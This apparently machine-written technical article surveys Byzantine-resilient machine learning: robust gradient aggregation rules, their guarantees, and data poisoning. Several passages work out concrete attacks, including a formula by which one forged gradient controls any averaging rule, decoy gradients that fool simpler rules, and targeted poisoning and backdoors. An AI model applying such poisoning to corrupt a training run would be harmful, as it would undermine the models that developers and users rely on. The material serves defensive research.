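# Byzantine-resilient machine learning and the poisoning of training data

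## Training with workers and data that cannot all be trusted

Byzantine-resilient machine learning is the study of how to train a model when some contributors are faulty or hostile. The contributors may be machines in a data centre, phones, user accounts, or people whose web pages end up in a training set. Ordinary training averages their contributions, and a single corrupt one can shift the average by any amount. Researchers therefore look for ways of combining contributions that still work when a minority is corrupt, and for attacks that defeat these methods. Related research covers data poisoning, in which the attacker does not interfere with the training process and only alters or adds training examples.

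Two groups started the work on Byzantine resilience in machine learning in 2017. In March, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues asked in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* how many arbitrarily misbehaving machines the standard training algorithm could tolerate. In May, Chen, Su and Xu asked nearly the same question in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* about phones that train a shared model without handing over their data. The closest earlier results covered either models with a single parameter or problems with a finite list of possible answers.

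### Gradient descent and the workers that feed it

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable values, its parameters. Write $d$ for their number and $\theta$ for the vector that lists them all. A loss function $Q(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on the data, and training is a search for a $\theta$ with a low loss. The gradient $\nabla Q(\theta)$ is also a vector with $d$ entries, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

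$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla Q(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets their size.

Batch gradient descent computes the exact gradient at each step, which takes a pass over every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a few examples drawn at random, called a mini-batch (now usually just a "batch"). The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate has some error, and the variance of that error is the gradient noise, $\sigma^2$. Averaging over 100 examples makes the typical error ten times smaller than using one. When the loss is shaped like a single bowl, each exact step shrinks the gap between the loss and its minimum by a constant factor, whereas after $t$ single-example steps the gap has shrunk only in proportion to $1/t$.

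The loss of a neural network does not have that shape. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of the 2017 researchers, compares it to many bowls of different heights in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019). The bottom of each bowl is a local minimum, a point from which every small move raises the loss, and descent settles into whichever bowl its path enters. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues explain in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) that for SGD on such losses, one can prove only that the parameters approach a flat region, where the gradient is close to zero. An attacker can therefore push the run gently toward a shallow bowl, and it will still converge as the theorem guarantees, but to a worse model.

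Large training runs split the gradient computation among many machines. In each round, a central machine, the parameter server, sends the current $\theta$ to $n$ workers, and each worker computes a gradient on its own examples and sends it back. The server then applies an aggregation rule, usually the average, to combine the $n$ gradients into the single one used for the update. The first reason for this arrangement was speed (Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train one image classifier in 2012). Privacy became another reason with federated learning, in which the data stay on people's phones and the phones act as workers. Chen and colleagues point out that an outsider can easily reprogram such a device. El Mhamdi extends the idea of a worker to accounts on a video platform, since what users watch and flag generates gradients for the recommendation model, making each account in effect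 a worker.

### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists already had a theory of groups that include traitors. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced its standard story in 1982, and El Mhamdi tells a version in which three generals surround a city. They can win if they attack together and withdraw safely if they retreat together. General A's intelligence favours attacking, B's favours retreating, and the city has bribed C. The three exchange messages and follow the majority. C sends "attack" to A and "retreat" to B, so A counts two votes for attacking, B counts two for retreating, and A attacks alone.

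Double-checking does not help. Suppose A and B compare what C told them. B reports that C voted to retreat, which contradicts the message A received, so somebody is lying, but A cannot tell whether it is C or B. Any sensible scheme also has to meet one requirement: when the honest generals all favour the same action, they take it. For all A knows, B is the traitor and C is an honest general who wants to attack, so A must attack. For all B knows, A is the traitor and C honestly wants to retreat, so B must retreat. Further rounds of messages change nothing, because C can keep up both stories. (Signatures would change things. B could show A the retreat order in C's own hand.)

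The same trick works in larger groups. Take 100 generals, 34 of them corrupt, with the 66 honest ones split evenly between attack and retreat. Each honest camp of 33 faces 67 others, most of them corrupt. With unsigned messages, $n$ participants can reach agreement despite $f$ corrupt ones only if $n \ge 3f+1$, so agreement fails once a third or more are corrupt. Banks depend on protocols that stay within this limit. Adding 10% to a balance and then subtracting $10 gives a different result from subtracting the $10 first, so the bank's machines have to agree on one order of events even while some of them are failing.

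### Agreement in many dimensions

Agreeing on a gradient, which is a list of $d$ numbers, is much harder than agreeing on whether to attack or retreat. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues took the first step toward agreement on numbers in 1986. Their paper *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* let participants start from real values and finish close together rather than exactly equal. In 2013 Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy extended this to vectors. All honest participants must end within a small distance $\epsilon$ of one another, and every output must lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them (for three points, the triangle they span). Vaidya and Garg (2013) independently reached similar results in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*.

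Running an ordinary protocol on each coordinate separately does not guarantee the hull condition. Vaidya and Garg give an example with three honest participants whose inputs are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, $(\tfrac16,\tfrac23,\tfrac16)$ and $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac23)$. Each input is a set of shares that add up to one. The protocol could output $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, which adds up to one half and so lies outside the hull of the honest inputs.

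The hull condition has a price in participants. Picture three of them in the plane, one at each corner of a triangle, with at most one corrupt. Nobody knows which one it is, so a safe output has to lie in the hull of the remaining two whichever corner one removes. That puts it on all three edges at once, and no such point exists. In $d$ dimensions the same thing happens with $d+1$ corners, so even when messages arrive on schedule the group needs at least $(d+1)f+1$ members. When delays have no upper limit, participants must also be ready to act without hearing from $f$ of the others, and the requirement becomes

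$$n > (d+2)f$$

For a model with a million parameters and a single corrupt participant, that is 1,000,003 participants.

The computation is just as bad. *Byzantine Computability and Combinatorial Topology* (Mendes, 2016) describes a protocol in which each participant collects the others' vectors every round and computes a "safe area". For every possible set of $f$ vectors, the participant takes the convex hull of the remaining vectors, and the safe area is the intersection of all these hulls. The participant then moves to a point inside it. Each round at least halves the spread of the honest vectors along one coordinate, and the protocol works through the $d$ coordinates one after another. With 100 participants, ten of them corrupt, the protocol could handle vectors of at most seven coordinates, and a safe area computed from all 100 vectors would be the intersection of about 17 trillion hulls.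 Blanchard and colleagues put the local work at $O(n^d)$, and observe that this may suit robots meeting in a room but not machine learning, where $d$ had already reached 160 billion.

Later protocols reduce some of these requirements. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) gives a protocol that needs only polynomial computation and $n \ge 3f+1$, whatever the dimension. But it assumes that every participant can run a test that distinguishes valid inputs from invalid ones. That is reasonable for signed transactions. For gradients it is hard to see what the test would be, since checking that a worker computed its gradient from real data means repeating much of the worker's computation.

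### What the server needs instead

Blanchard and colleagues considered replication, the standard remedy for unreliable machines, in which every machine performs the same operations and the group votes on the result. If the workers agree on a data sample and all process it, they repeat the same heavy computation $n$ times, which defeats the purpose of having many workers. If they agree on one worker's proposed update, they cannot check that it came from real data. Damaskinos and colleagues add that honest workers should return different gradients, because each draws different examples, and that keeping only one gradient discards the other workers' computation.

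Training doesn't require the workers to agree because only the server has to choose an update. Each worker sends one vector to one recipient, so a faulty worker can't use C's trick of telling two generals different things. The server also doesn't need the exact gradient, which SGD never had. It needs a vector that points downhill on average and is not much too long. A somewhat wrong gradient reduces accuracy somewhat, but the next step starts from wherever the last one ended. Chen and colleagues analyze this for bowl-shaped losses. If the error of the aggregated gradient never exceeds a fixed amount $\xi$ plus a small enough multiple of the distance to the best parameters, descent approaches those parameters exponentially fast until it is within a distance proportional to $\xi$.

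With this setup, the number of corrupt workers that can be tolerated no longer has to shrink as $d$ grows, though dimension still affects the size of the error. The limit also rises from a third of the workers to just under half, since no rule can tell which side is honest once corrupt workers are as numerous as honest ones. The setup requires a server that everyone trusts, which both 2017 groups assume. Blanchard and colleagues note that ordinary replication can protect the server, which is plausible because its job is small and deterministic compared with the workers'.

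### Gradient attacks and data poisoning

A Byzantine worker may send the server anything, and sending forged gradients is called a gradient attack. In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training examples, and workers compute gradients from them honestly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that a Byzantine worker could send any vector that a worker with poisoned data would send. A defence proved against $f$ Byzantine workers therefore also covers $f$ workers with poisoned data, though whether poisoned data can do as much damage is a separate question. They also distinguish workers whose whole local dataset is open to corruption, such as hijacked phones, from workers who hold a few bad examples among many good ones, such as companies that scrape the web.

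An availability attack aims to make the trained model useless in general, while a targeted attack aims to change its output for particular inputs. El Mhamdi gives the example of a search for "medical advice for young parents on vaccine" on a video platform. A small number of hyperactive accounts could pull the averaged gradient until the model returns anti-vaccine propaganda, while the rest of the service works as before. A backdoor is narrower still, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Damaskinos and colleagues cover all of these by defining the adversary's goal as making training end in a different state from the one it would otherwise have reached. Defenders who check only overall accuracy will catch a successful availability attack but may well miss a backdoor.

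Theoretical work usually makes worst-case assumptions about what the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see every honest gradient before sending their own, and coordinate. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker see all the training data and the server's random numbers, and they allow the set of corrupt machines to change between rounds, with at most $f$ corrupt at a time. Damaskinos and colleagues also give the attacker unlimited computing power.

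Assuming an omniscient attacker is easier to justify as a basis for defence than as a forecast of real attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues report the obvious objection that such omniscience is largely fictitious, since a real worker sees only its own small part of the system. But a guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker does not depend on guessing what a real one knows, and a real one may know quite a lot. Someone who can download similar data and train a similar model can estimate what the honest gradients look like. The same guarantee also covers accidents. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the 2017 paper, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets among the causes of failure. However, planning for the worst case may lead to an overly cautious rule that discards useful gradients to guard against an attack nobody could carry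 out.

### An example as a worker

Most training data never passes through a hijacked phone. It sits in one organisation's storage, and machines the organisation controls compute every gradient. The Byzantine theory still applies, because of how a batch gradient is built. For a batch of $n$ examples the update uses

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient computed from example $i$. This is the same formula as the server's average over $n$ workers. Each example in the batch plays the role of a worker, and a poisoned example plays the role of a Byzantine one. The fraction $f/n$ becomes the poisoned share, whether it counts machines, accounts or documents.

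Poisoned examples differ from Byzantine workers in ways that mostly restrict the attacker. A Byzantine worker picks its vector after seeing everyone else's, whereas a poisoned example was usually written long before the run began. The example's gradient depends on the model's current parameters, so the attacker has to plan for parameters that do not exist yet. There may also be vectors that no example can produce as a gradient.

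A machine takes part in every round, whereas examples enter batches at random, so the poisoned share varies from step to step even when the attacker does nothing new. If 1% of a large dataset is poisoned and batches hold 100 examples, the average batch contains one poisoned example, but about 37% of batches contain none and about 8% contain three or more, which is too many for a rule built to tolerate at most two corrupt gradients.

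## Robust aggregation rules and why averaging fails

Averaging belongs to the family of linear rules, which multiply each gradient by a fixed weight and add up the results:

$$F(g_1,\dots,g_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,g_i$$

A plain average has $\lambda_i=1/n$ for every worker. A server that trusts some workers more than others could use unequal weights, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that this doesn't help, because a single Byzantine worker controls the output of every linear rule. Say the attacker holds worker $n$, whose weight is not zero, and wants the output to be some vector $U$. Worker $n$ sends

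$$g_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i\,g_i\Big)$$

The server multiplies the malicious worker's vector by $\lambda_n$ and adds the honest terms, which cancel, leaving $U$, the vector the attacker chose. If the server cuts that worker's weight tenfold, the worker can get the same result by sending a vector ten times as long. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which worker to ignore.

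The formula uses the honest gradients, so an attacker must see them or estimate them well to control the average exactly. An attacker who knows nothing about them mainly loses precision, because a large enough vector still dominates the average.

Suppose five workers are training a model with two parameters. The four honest ones send $(1,0)$, $(1,0.2)$, $(0.9,0.2)$ and $(1.1,-0.1)$, which average to $(1,0.075)$. The fifth sends $(-10,5)$. The average of all five is $(-1.2,1.06)$, which points backwards, so the update raises the loss. To exactly reverse the honest average, the attacker would send $(-9,-0.675)$.

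### Why no rule survives half

Suppose half the workers send a vector $a$ and the other half send $b$. The server receives the same messages whether the first half is honest and the second is lying or the reverse, so any aggregation rule gives the same output in both cases. If $a$ and $b$ are 1,000 apart, that output is at least 500 from one of them, and in one of the two cases that vector is the correct one. The attacker chooses the distance between $a$ and $b$, so the error has no limit.

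In statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupt inputs that lets an attacker move it arbitrarily far. A single corrupt worker can do this to the average, and by the argument above, no rule has a breakdown point higher than one half. That argument assumes that the server has only the gradients. A server that also has some trusted data could check each gradient against that data, and then the limit need not apply.

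### Medians and the trimmed mean

The average of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Because of the squaring, a vector twice as far away pulls twice as hard. The geometric median drops the square:

$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z-g_i\|$$

Every gradient pulls on the median with the same force regardless of its distance, so a vector a thousand times farther from the median than $(-10,5)$, in the same direction, would have no more influence.

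One can work out how far a corrupt minority can drag the result. Let $r_i$ be the distance from honest gradient $i$ to the honest average, and let $D$ be the distance from the honest average to the geometric median. Moving from the honest average to the geometric median raises the distance to honest gradient $i$ by at least $D-2r_i$, and lowers the distance to each forged gradient by at most $D$. The total can't go up, since the geometric median minimises it, so

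$$(n-2f)\,D\;\le\;2\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} r_i$$

In the five-worker example, the four honest distances add up to about 0.56, so the geometric median stays within 0.37 of the honest average whatever the fifth worker sends. The bound holds for any $f<n/2$ but weakens as $f$ approaches $n/2$. With 20 workers, $D$ is at most 2.7 times the average honest distance if four are corrupt, and at most 11 times if nine are.

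No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it by repeatedly re-weighting an average, and each pass takes time proportional to $nd$. In the other 2017 paper, Chen and colleagues first average the workers' gradients in groups, then take the geometric median of the group averages. Grouping reduces the noise, but one corrupt worker can corrupt its whole group's average, so the server needs more than $2f$ groups.

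The coordinate-wise median is a simpler rule. For each parameter, the server sorts the $n$ values it received and keeps the middle one. In the example, the sorted first coordinates are $-10, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1$ and the sorted second coordinates are $-0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 5$, so the result is $(1, 0.2)$.

That happens to be a gradient one of the honest workers sent, but in general the coordinate-wise median mixes values from different workers and can return a vector unlike any of theirs. For Vaidya and Garg's three honest vectors, even with no attacker, it returns $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, which lies outside their convex hull and is half the size of their average. The median can also stall training without an attacker. If only a third of the workers have data that affect some parameter, the other two thirds send zero for it, so the median is zero and the parameter never moves.

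The trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the average. For each parameter the server discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\frac{v_{(f+1)}+v_{(f+2)}+\cdots+v_{(n-f)}}{n-2f}$$

where $v_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With $f=1$, the example leaves $0.9,1,1$ and $0,0.2,0.2$, and the result is about $(0.97,0.13)$. A forged value can survive the trimming, but it can't do so while standing outside the honest range. If it survives, the server discarded $f$ values at least as large, and at most $f-1$ of those were also forged, so at least one honest value is as large. The same holds at the lower end.

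The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean both tolerate any corrupt minority of workers. Both take about $nd\log n$ operations with sorting, or on the order of $nd$ with a faster selection method. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the operator to set $f$, and its guarantee no longer holds if more than $f$ workers are corrupt.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) compares the two rules statistically, with each of the $n$ workers holding $b$ examples. Up to constants and logarithms, the error of training with the trimmed mean is

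$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nb}}$$

The first term comes from the corrupt workers. The second comes from having a finite amount of data and would be there with no attack. The median's guarantee rests on weaker assumptions, but the median has a further error of $1/b$, because the median of skewed data differs from the mean, and a worker's gradient is more skewed when it is computed from few examples. With 1,000 workers, ten of them corrupt, and 100 examples each, the formula gives roughly 0.004 for the trimmed mean and 0.014 for the median. The median is therefore a poor choice when many workers hold little data each, as is usual with phones.

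*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses both rules because they are simple and fast, but states that their error scales suboptimally with $d$.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

A server can also compare whole gradients to find which ones lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of doing this before choosing a third.

One robust method is to examine every subset of $n-f$ gradients and pick the most compact. But the number of subsets grows very quickly, as it does when computing a safe area. With 20 workers, four of them corrupt, there are already 4,845.

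Another rule is to return whichever gradient has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the rest. This takes little computation and tolerates one Byzantine worker, but two can defeat it. Say seven workers train a model with a single parameter, and the five honest ones all send 1. The attacker wants the server to pick $-5$, so one corrupt worker sends $-5$ and the other sends $-35$, which brings the average of all seven gradients to $-5$. The sum of squared distances is 1,080 from $-5$ and 1,332 from 1, so the server picks $-5$. The attacker can get any value picked this way by making the second corrupt gradient extreme enough.

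The decoy works because it counts in everyone's sum. Blanchard and colleagues therefore score each gradient only against its nearest neighbours. They named the resulting rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It has three steps:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
2. For each gradient, add up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ closest neighbours. This sum is its score.
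3. Return the gradient with the lowest score.

In the seven-worker case each gradient has three neighbours. An honest gradient scores 0, the forged $-5$ scores 108, and Krum returns 1. In the five-worker example each has two neighbours, and the scores are:

| Gradient | Two nearest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| $(1,0.2)$ | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.05 |
| $(0.9,0.2)$ | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.06 |
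| $(1.1,-0.1)$ | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| $(-10,5)$ | 141.85, 144.04 | 285.89 |

Krum returns $(1,0.2)$, the same answer as the coordinate-wise median.

Krum may select a forged gradient, and the proof has to show that this does limited harm. A forged gradient can be selected only if its score is no higher than any honest gradient's, so it's enough to show that honest scores are small. An honest gradient has $n-f-2$ neighbours and $f+1$ non-neighbours. At most $f$ of the non-neighbours are forged, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour. Any forged neighbour is therefore no farther away than some other honest gradient. Distances among honest gradients therefore limit the selected gradient's score, and so limit how far a selected forgery can be from the true gradient.

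The argument needs $2f+2<n$, which is slightly stricter than a simple majority: five workers tolerate one corrupt worker, and 20 tolerate eight.

Krum takes on the order of $n^2(d+\log n)$ operations, nearly all of them to compute the pairwise distances. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, say that $d$ commonly reaches a billion. For a model of that size and 20 workers, averaging takes 20 billion additions, while Krum compares 190 pairs of billion-entry vectors, which is about ten times the work but tolerable. The growth with the number of workers is more of a problem, and *PIRATE* (2019), a proposal for blockchain-secured training, names it as an obstacle to scaling. Still, the approach was usable only because its running time is linear in $d$, unlike that of the multidimensional agreement protocols, which grows as $n^d$.

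Krum's larger weakness is that it discards all but one of the $n$ gradients. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ best instead. The 2017 preprint defined it as running Krum $m$ times, removing the selected gradient each time, which multiplies the computation by $m$. It also suggested scoring once and averaging the $m$ gradients with the lowest scores, but left open whether that version was safe. "Multi-Krum" now usually means this faster version. In the five-worker example with $m=n-f=4$, it keeps the four honest gradients and returns their average, $(1,0.075)$.

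### Pointing downhill on average

To prove anything about training with such rules, one needs a definition of a good enough output. Blanchard and colleagues proposed $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilience, which assumes that honest gradients are independent random estimates of the true gradient $\nabla Q$. A rule $F$ is $(\alpha,f)$-resilient, for some angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions:

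- On average the output points roughly the right way: $\langle \mathbb{E}F,\nabla Q\rangle\ge(1-\sin\alpha)\,\|\nabla Q\|^2>0$.
- The output is not wildly variable. For $r=2,3,4$, a combination of the honest gradients' own moments up to order $r$ bounds $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$.

In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi calls the first condition staying in the "correct cone". An update inside the cone lowers the loss on average if the step is small enough. The second, more technical condition prevents the attacker from occasionally making the output enormous, which would ruin training even if the average direction were fine.

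Krum satisfies the definition when $2f+2<n$ and the honest gradients are accurate enough:

$$c(n,f)\,\sigma<\|\nabla Q\|,\qquad c(n,f)=\sqrt{2\Big(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\Big)}$$

For 20 workers and four corrupt, $c$ is about 9.5, so the noise in an honest gradient has to be under about a tenth of the gradient's length. If the noise in a single example's gradient is ten times as large as the true gradient, each worker needs a batch of more than 9,000 examples to meet this limit. If every coordinate is about equally noisy, $\sigma$ grows with $\sqrt d$, which gives an attacker more room as models grow.

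The condition must also fail eventually, since $\|\nabla Q\|$ shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the parameters reach a region where the gradient norm is at most $c(n,f)\,\sigma$. Inside that region, the attacker can disguise malicious gradients as noise and use them to steer the parameters.

### The robustness coefficient

A later definition drops the assumptions about randomness. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors whatever and any subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

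$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average over $S$. The left side is the rule's squared error if $S$ is the honest group, and the fraction on the right is the variance within that group. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know which group is honest.

In the five-worker example, the honest variance is about 0.022. The squared error is 266 times that variance for the plain average, 0.71 times for Krum and the coordinate-wise median, and 0.21 times for the trimmed mean. These ratios are for one set of inputs, but $\kappa$ has to cover the worst set. For the plain average, $\kappa$ is infinite.

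No rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose $f=4$ and, of 20 workers, 16 send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the same values could arise if the four that sent 1 are honest and four of the zeros are forged. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so the rule's output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. The same calculation for general $n$ and $f$ gives $f/(n-2f)$.

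For years researchers quoted whatever $\kappa$ they could prove. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, point out that this doesn't pin down a property of the rule, since a rule that is robust with $\kappa=5$ is also robust with $\kappa=50$. They define the coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the smallest value that works and bound it from both sides. For Krum with even $n$ they prove

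$$\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2}\;\le\;\kappa^*\;\le\;(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$$

and for Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ and $n>3f$,

$$\frac{4f}{n-2f}\;\le\;\kappa^*\;\le\;\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

With $n=20$ and $f=4$, Krum's coefficient lies between about 1.29 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's between about 1.33 and 4.4. Krum's earlier bounds were 0.33 and 8, so the new work mainly improves the lower bound.

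The lower bounds come from specific inputs that show the weaknesses of both rules. For Krum, let nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0, with all four corrupt workers among the zeros. Krum returns 0, the majority value, although the honest average is $9/16$. For Multi-Krum, let four honest workers send $-1$, twelve honest workers send 0, and the four corrupt workers send a number just below 1. The rule has to drop four gradients, and it drops the honest ones at $-1$ because they are slightly further from 0 than the forged ones. It keeps all the forged gradients, so the output is about $+0.25$, while the honest average is $-0.25$.

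Squaring the earlier bound on the geometric median gives $\kappa^*\le4\big(\tfrac{n-f}{n-2f}\big)^2$. The coordinate-wise median has the same bound, because the two medians coincide on a single coordinate and the squared errors add up across coordinates. Both medians also return 0 on the nine-against-eleven input, so they share Krum's lower bound. For the trimmed mean, *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives $\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$. None of these bounds on $\kappa$ depends on $d$, though the variance that $\kappa$ multiplies does.

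| Rule | Corrupt workers tolerated | Server cost | $\kappa^*$ for $n=20$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | $nd$ | infinite |
| Geometric median | $f<n/2$ | $nd$ per pass | 1.29 to 7.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f<n/2$ | about $nd$ | 1.29 to 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | $f<n/2$ | about $nd$ | 0.33 to 2.7 |
| Krum | $2f+2<n$ | $n^2d$ | 1.29 to 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $2f+2<n$ | $n^2d$ | 1.33 to 4.4 |

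The tolerance for Krum and Multi-Krum is the 2017 condition. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it was necessary. The 2026 upper bounds hold for every $f<n/2$, but they apply to a slightly different score. Bareilles and colleagues count each gradient's $n-f$ nearest gradients, including itself, which is one more neighbour than the original score uses. This can change which gradient Krum selects, and in the five-worker example it makes Krum return $(1,0)$.

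They describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. That is true of robustness as measured by $\kappa$, but *Supplementary proofs*, a 2019 technical report accompanying *AGGREGATHOR*, had already proved that Multi-Krum meets a weaker standard, which guarantees convergence but doesn't limit where training converges to. The report also proved a slowdown of $\sqrt{m/n}$ relative to averaging when nobody attacks. If Multi-Krum averages 16 of 20 gradients, the loss in speed is about 11%.

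The trimmed mean has the best guarantee in the table, even though it and the coordinate-wise median take the least computation of the robust rules. Its advantage grows when few workers are corrupt. With 100 workers and one corrupt, the upper bound on the coefficient is about 0.06 for the trimmed mean, 1.3 for Multi-Krum and 5.9 for Krum. Krum's lower bound is 0.98 even in this case, because it returns a single gradient, which leaves an error about as large as the spread of the honest gradients however rare the attackers are. Multi-Krum's lower bound is 0.04, and nobody has closed the gap between its bounds, so its true coefficient could be close to the trimmed mean's or 30 times larger.

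Multi-Krum's upper bound also depends on $m$, the number of gradients it averages. The bound stays at Krum's level for small $m$ and then falls. With 20 workers, four of them corrupt, it starts to fall at $m=10$. When corrupt workers are very rare, it starts to fall when $m$ is about 17% of $n$, the number of workers.

### What the coefficient implies for training

Allouah and colleagues prove a convergence theorem in which $\kappa$ appears directly. Each worker computes an exact gradient on its own data, and the server takes $T$ steps with a suitable learning rate and keeps the parameters $\hat\theta$ from the step where the aggregated gradient was shortest. Then

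$$\|\nabla Q_H(\hat\theta)\|^2\;\le\;4\kappa\,\zeta^2+\frac{4L\,\big(Q_H(\theta_0)-Q^*\big)}{T}$$

Here $Q_H$ is the average loss over the honest workers, $Q^*$ is its lowest possible value, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity, the variance among honest workers caused by differences in their data. The second term disappears as training goes on, leaving the first term as the error that corrupt workers can cause no matter how long training runs.

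If all honest workers have the same data, $\zeta^2$ is zero and any rule with a finite $\kappa$ reaches a stationary point. Otherwise the choice of rule matters. With 20 workers, four of them corrupt, $4\kappa$ is at most 31 for Krum, 18 for Multi-Krum and 11 for the trimmed mean. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,\zeta^2$. The trimmed mean matches that order when $f$ is well below $n/2$, but Krum and the medians do not.

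These guarantees can also be empty. If honest gradients differ from one another by about as much as their average length, then $31\,\zeta^2$ exceeds the squared gradient before training begins, so the theorem's bound already holds without any training. Phones with very different users could easily produce such gradients.

Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing as a remedy, which the server performs before applying any aggregation rule. It replaces each gradient with the average of the $n-f$ gradients closest to it, including itself. In the five-worker example, the four honest gradients are one another's closest, so each becomes $(1,0.075)$. The forged one becomes $(-1.775,1.35)$, and the coordinate-wise median of the five is exactly the honest average. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$ for Krum and both medians, which makes all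 of them optimal up to a constant. Mixing requires computing all the pairwise distances, so the coordinate-wise rules, which need little computation on their own, then need about as much as Krum.

The coefficient also gives a tighter bound on the effect of gradient noise than the older analysis. When honest gradients are independent estimates of the same $\nabla Q$, the average output of a rule lies within $\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma$ of the true gradient. For Krum with 20 workers, four of them corrupt, that distance is at most $2.8\,\sigma$, compared with $9.5\,\sigma$ in the 2017 proof. The batch therefore has to exceed only about 780 examples instead of 9,000. Workers can reduce the noise further by sending a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum.

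### The 2017 experiments and the price of robustness

Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum on two small datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and spambase (4,601 emails). Honest workers drew batches of only three examples. One set of runs had no corrupt workers, and in the other a third of the workers were corrupt. The omniscient attackers sent the opposite of the true gradient, scaled up. Under attack, training failed with averaging but still worked with Krum.

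With no attack, though, Krum lagged far behind averaging, which bothered the conference's reviewers most. It lagged because its updates use less data. If 20 workers each use three examples, an averaged update draws on all 60, while Krum's draws on three. The same paper proposed two remedies. One was larger batches, which it evaluated by the error at round 500, and the other was Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$. According to *PIRATE*, Multi-Krum's error with 33% omniscient attackers was almost the same as with none.

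A reviewer of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues voted against it, arguing that nobody would accept such a loss of accuracy unless they were sure that a third of their machines would turn hostile, and that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates. This is a fair point about accidental failures. If a machine stalls, the server counts its gradient as zero, which only makes the average slightly smaller. But the argument fails for deliberate attacks, because a single attacker among a thousand workers can control any linear rule, including averaging. The reviewer was also judging mainly plain Krum, which hardly anyone would choose today.

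Another reviewer had narrower complaints. Both datasets fit easily on one machine, so the experiments simulated distributed training more than they tested it. At a batch size of 100, 500 rounds cover 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, so the comparison covered only early training. Setting $m=n-f$ also requires knowing $f$, but in practice an operator has to guess the worst case. If the guess is too high, Multi-Krum wastes honest gradients, and if it is too low, the proofs no longer apply.

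*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) repeated the comparison with more rules, on MNIST and on the colour images of CIFAR-10. With no corrupt workers, the geometric median and Multi-Krum did as well as averaging, while Krum was among the slowest. So the slowdown that worried the reviewers comes largely from Krum's use of a single gradient, at least on these tasks.

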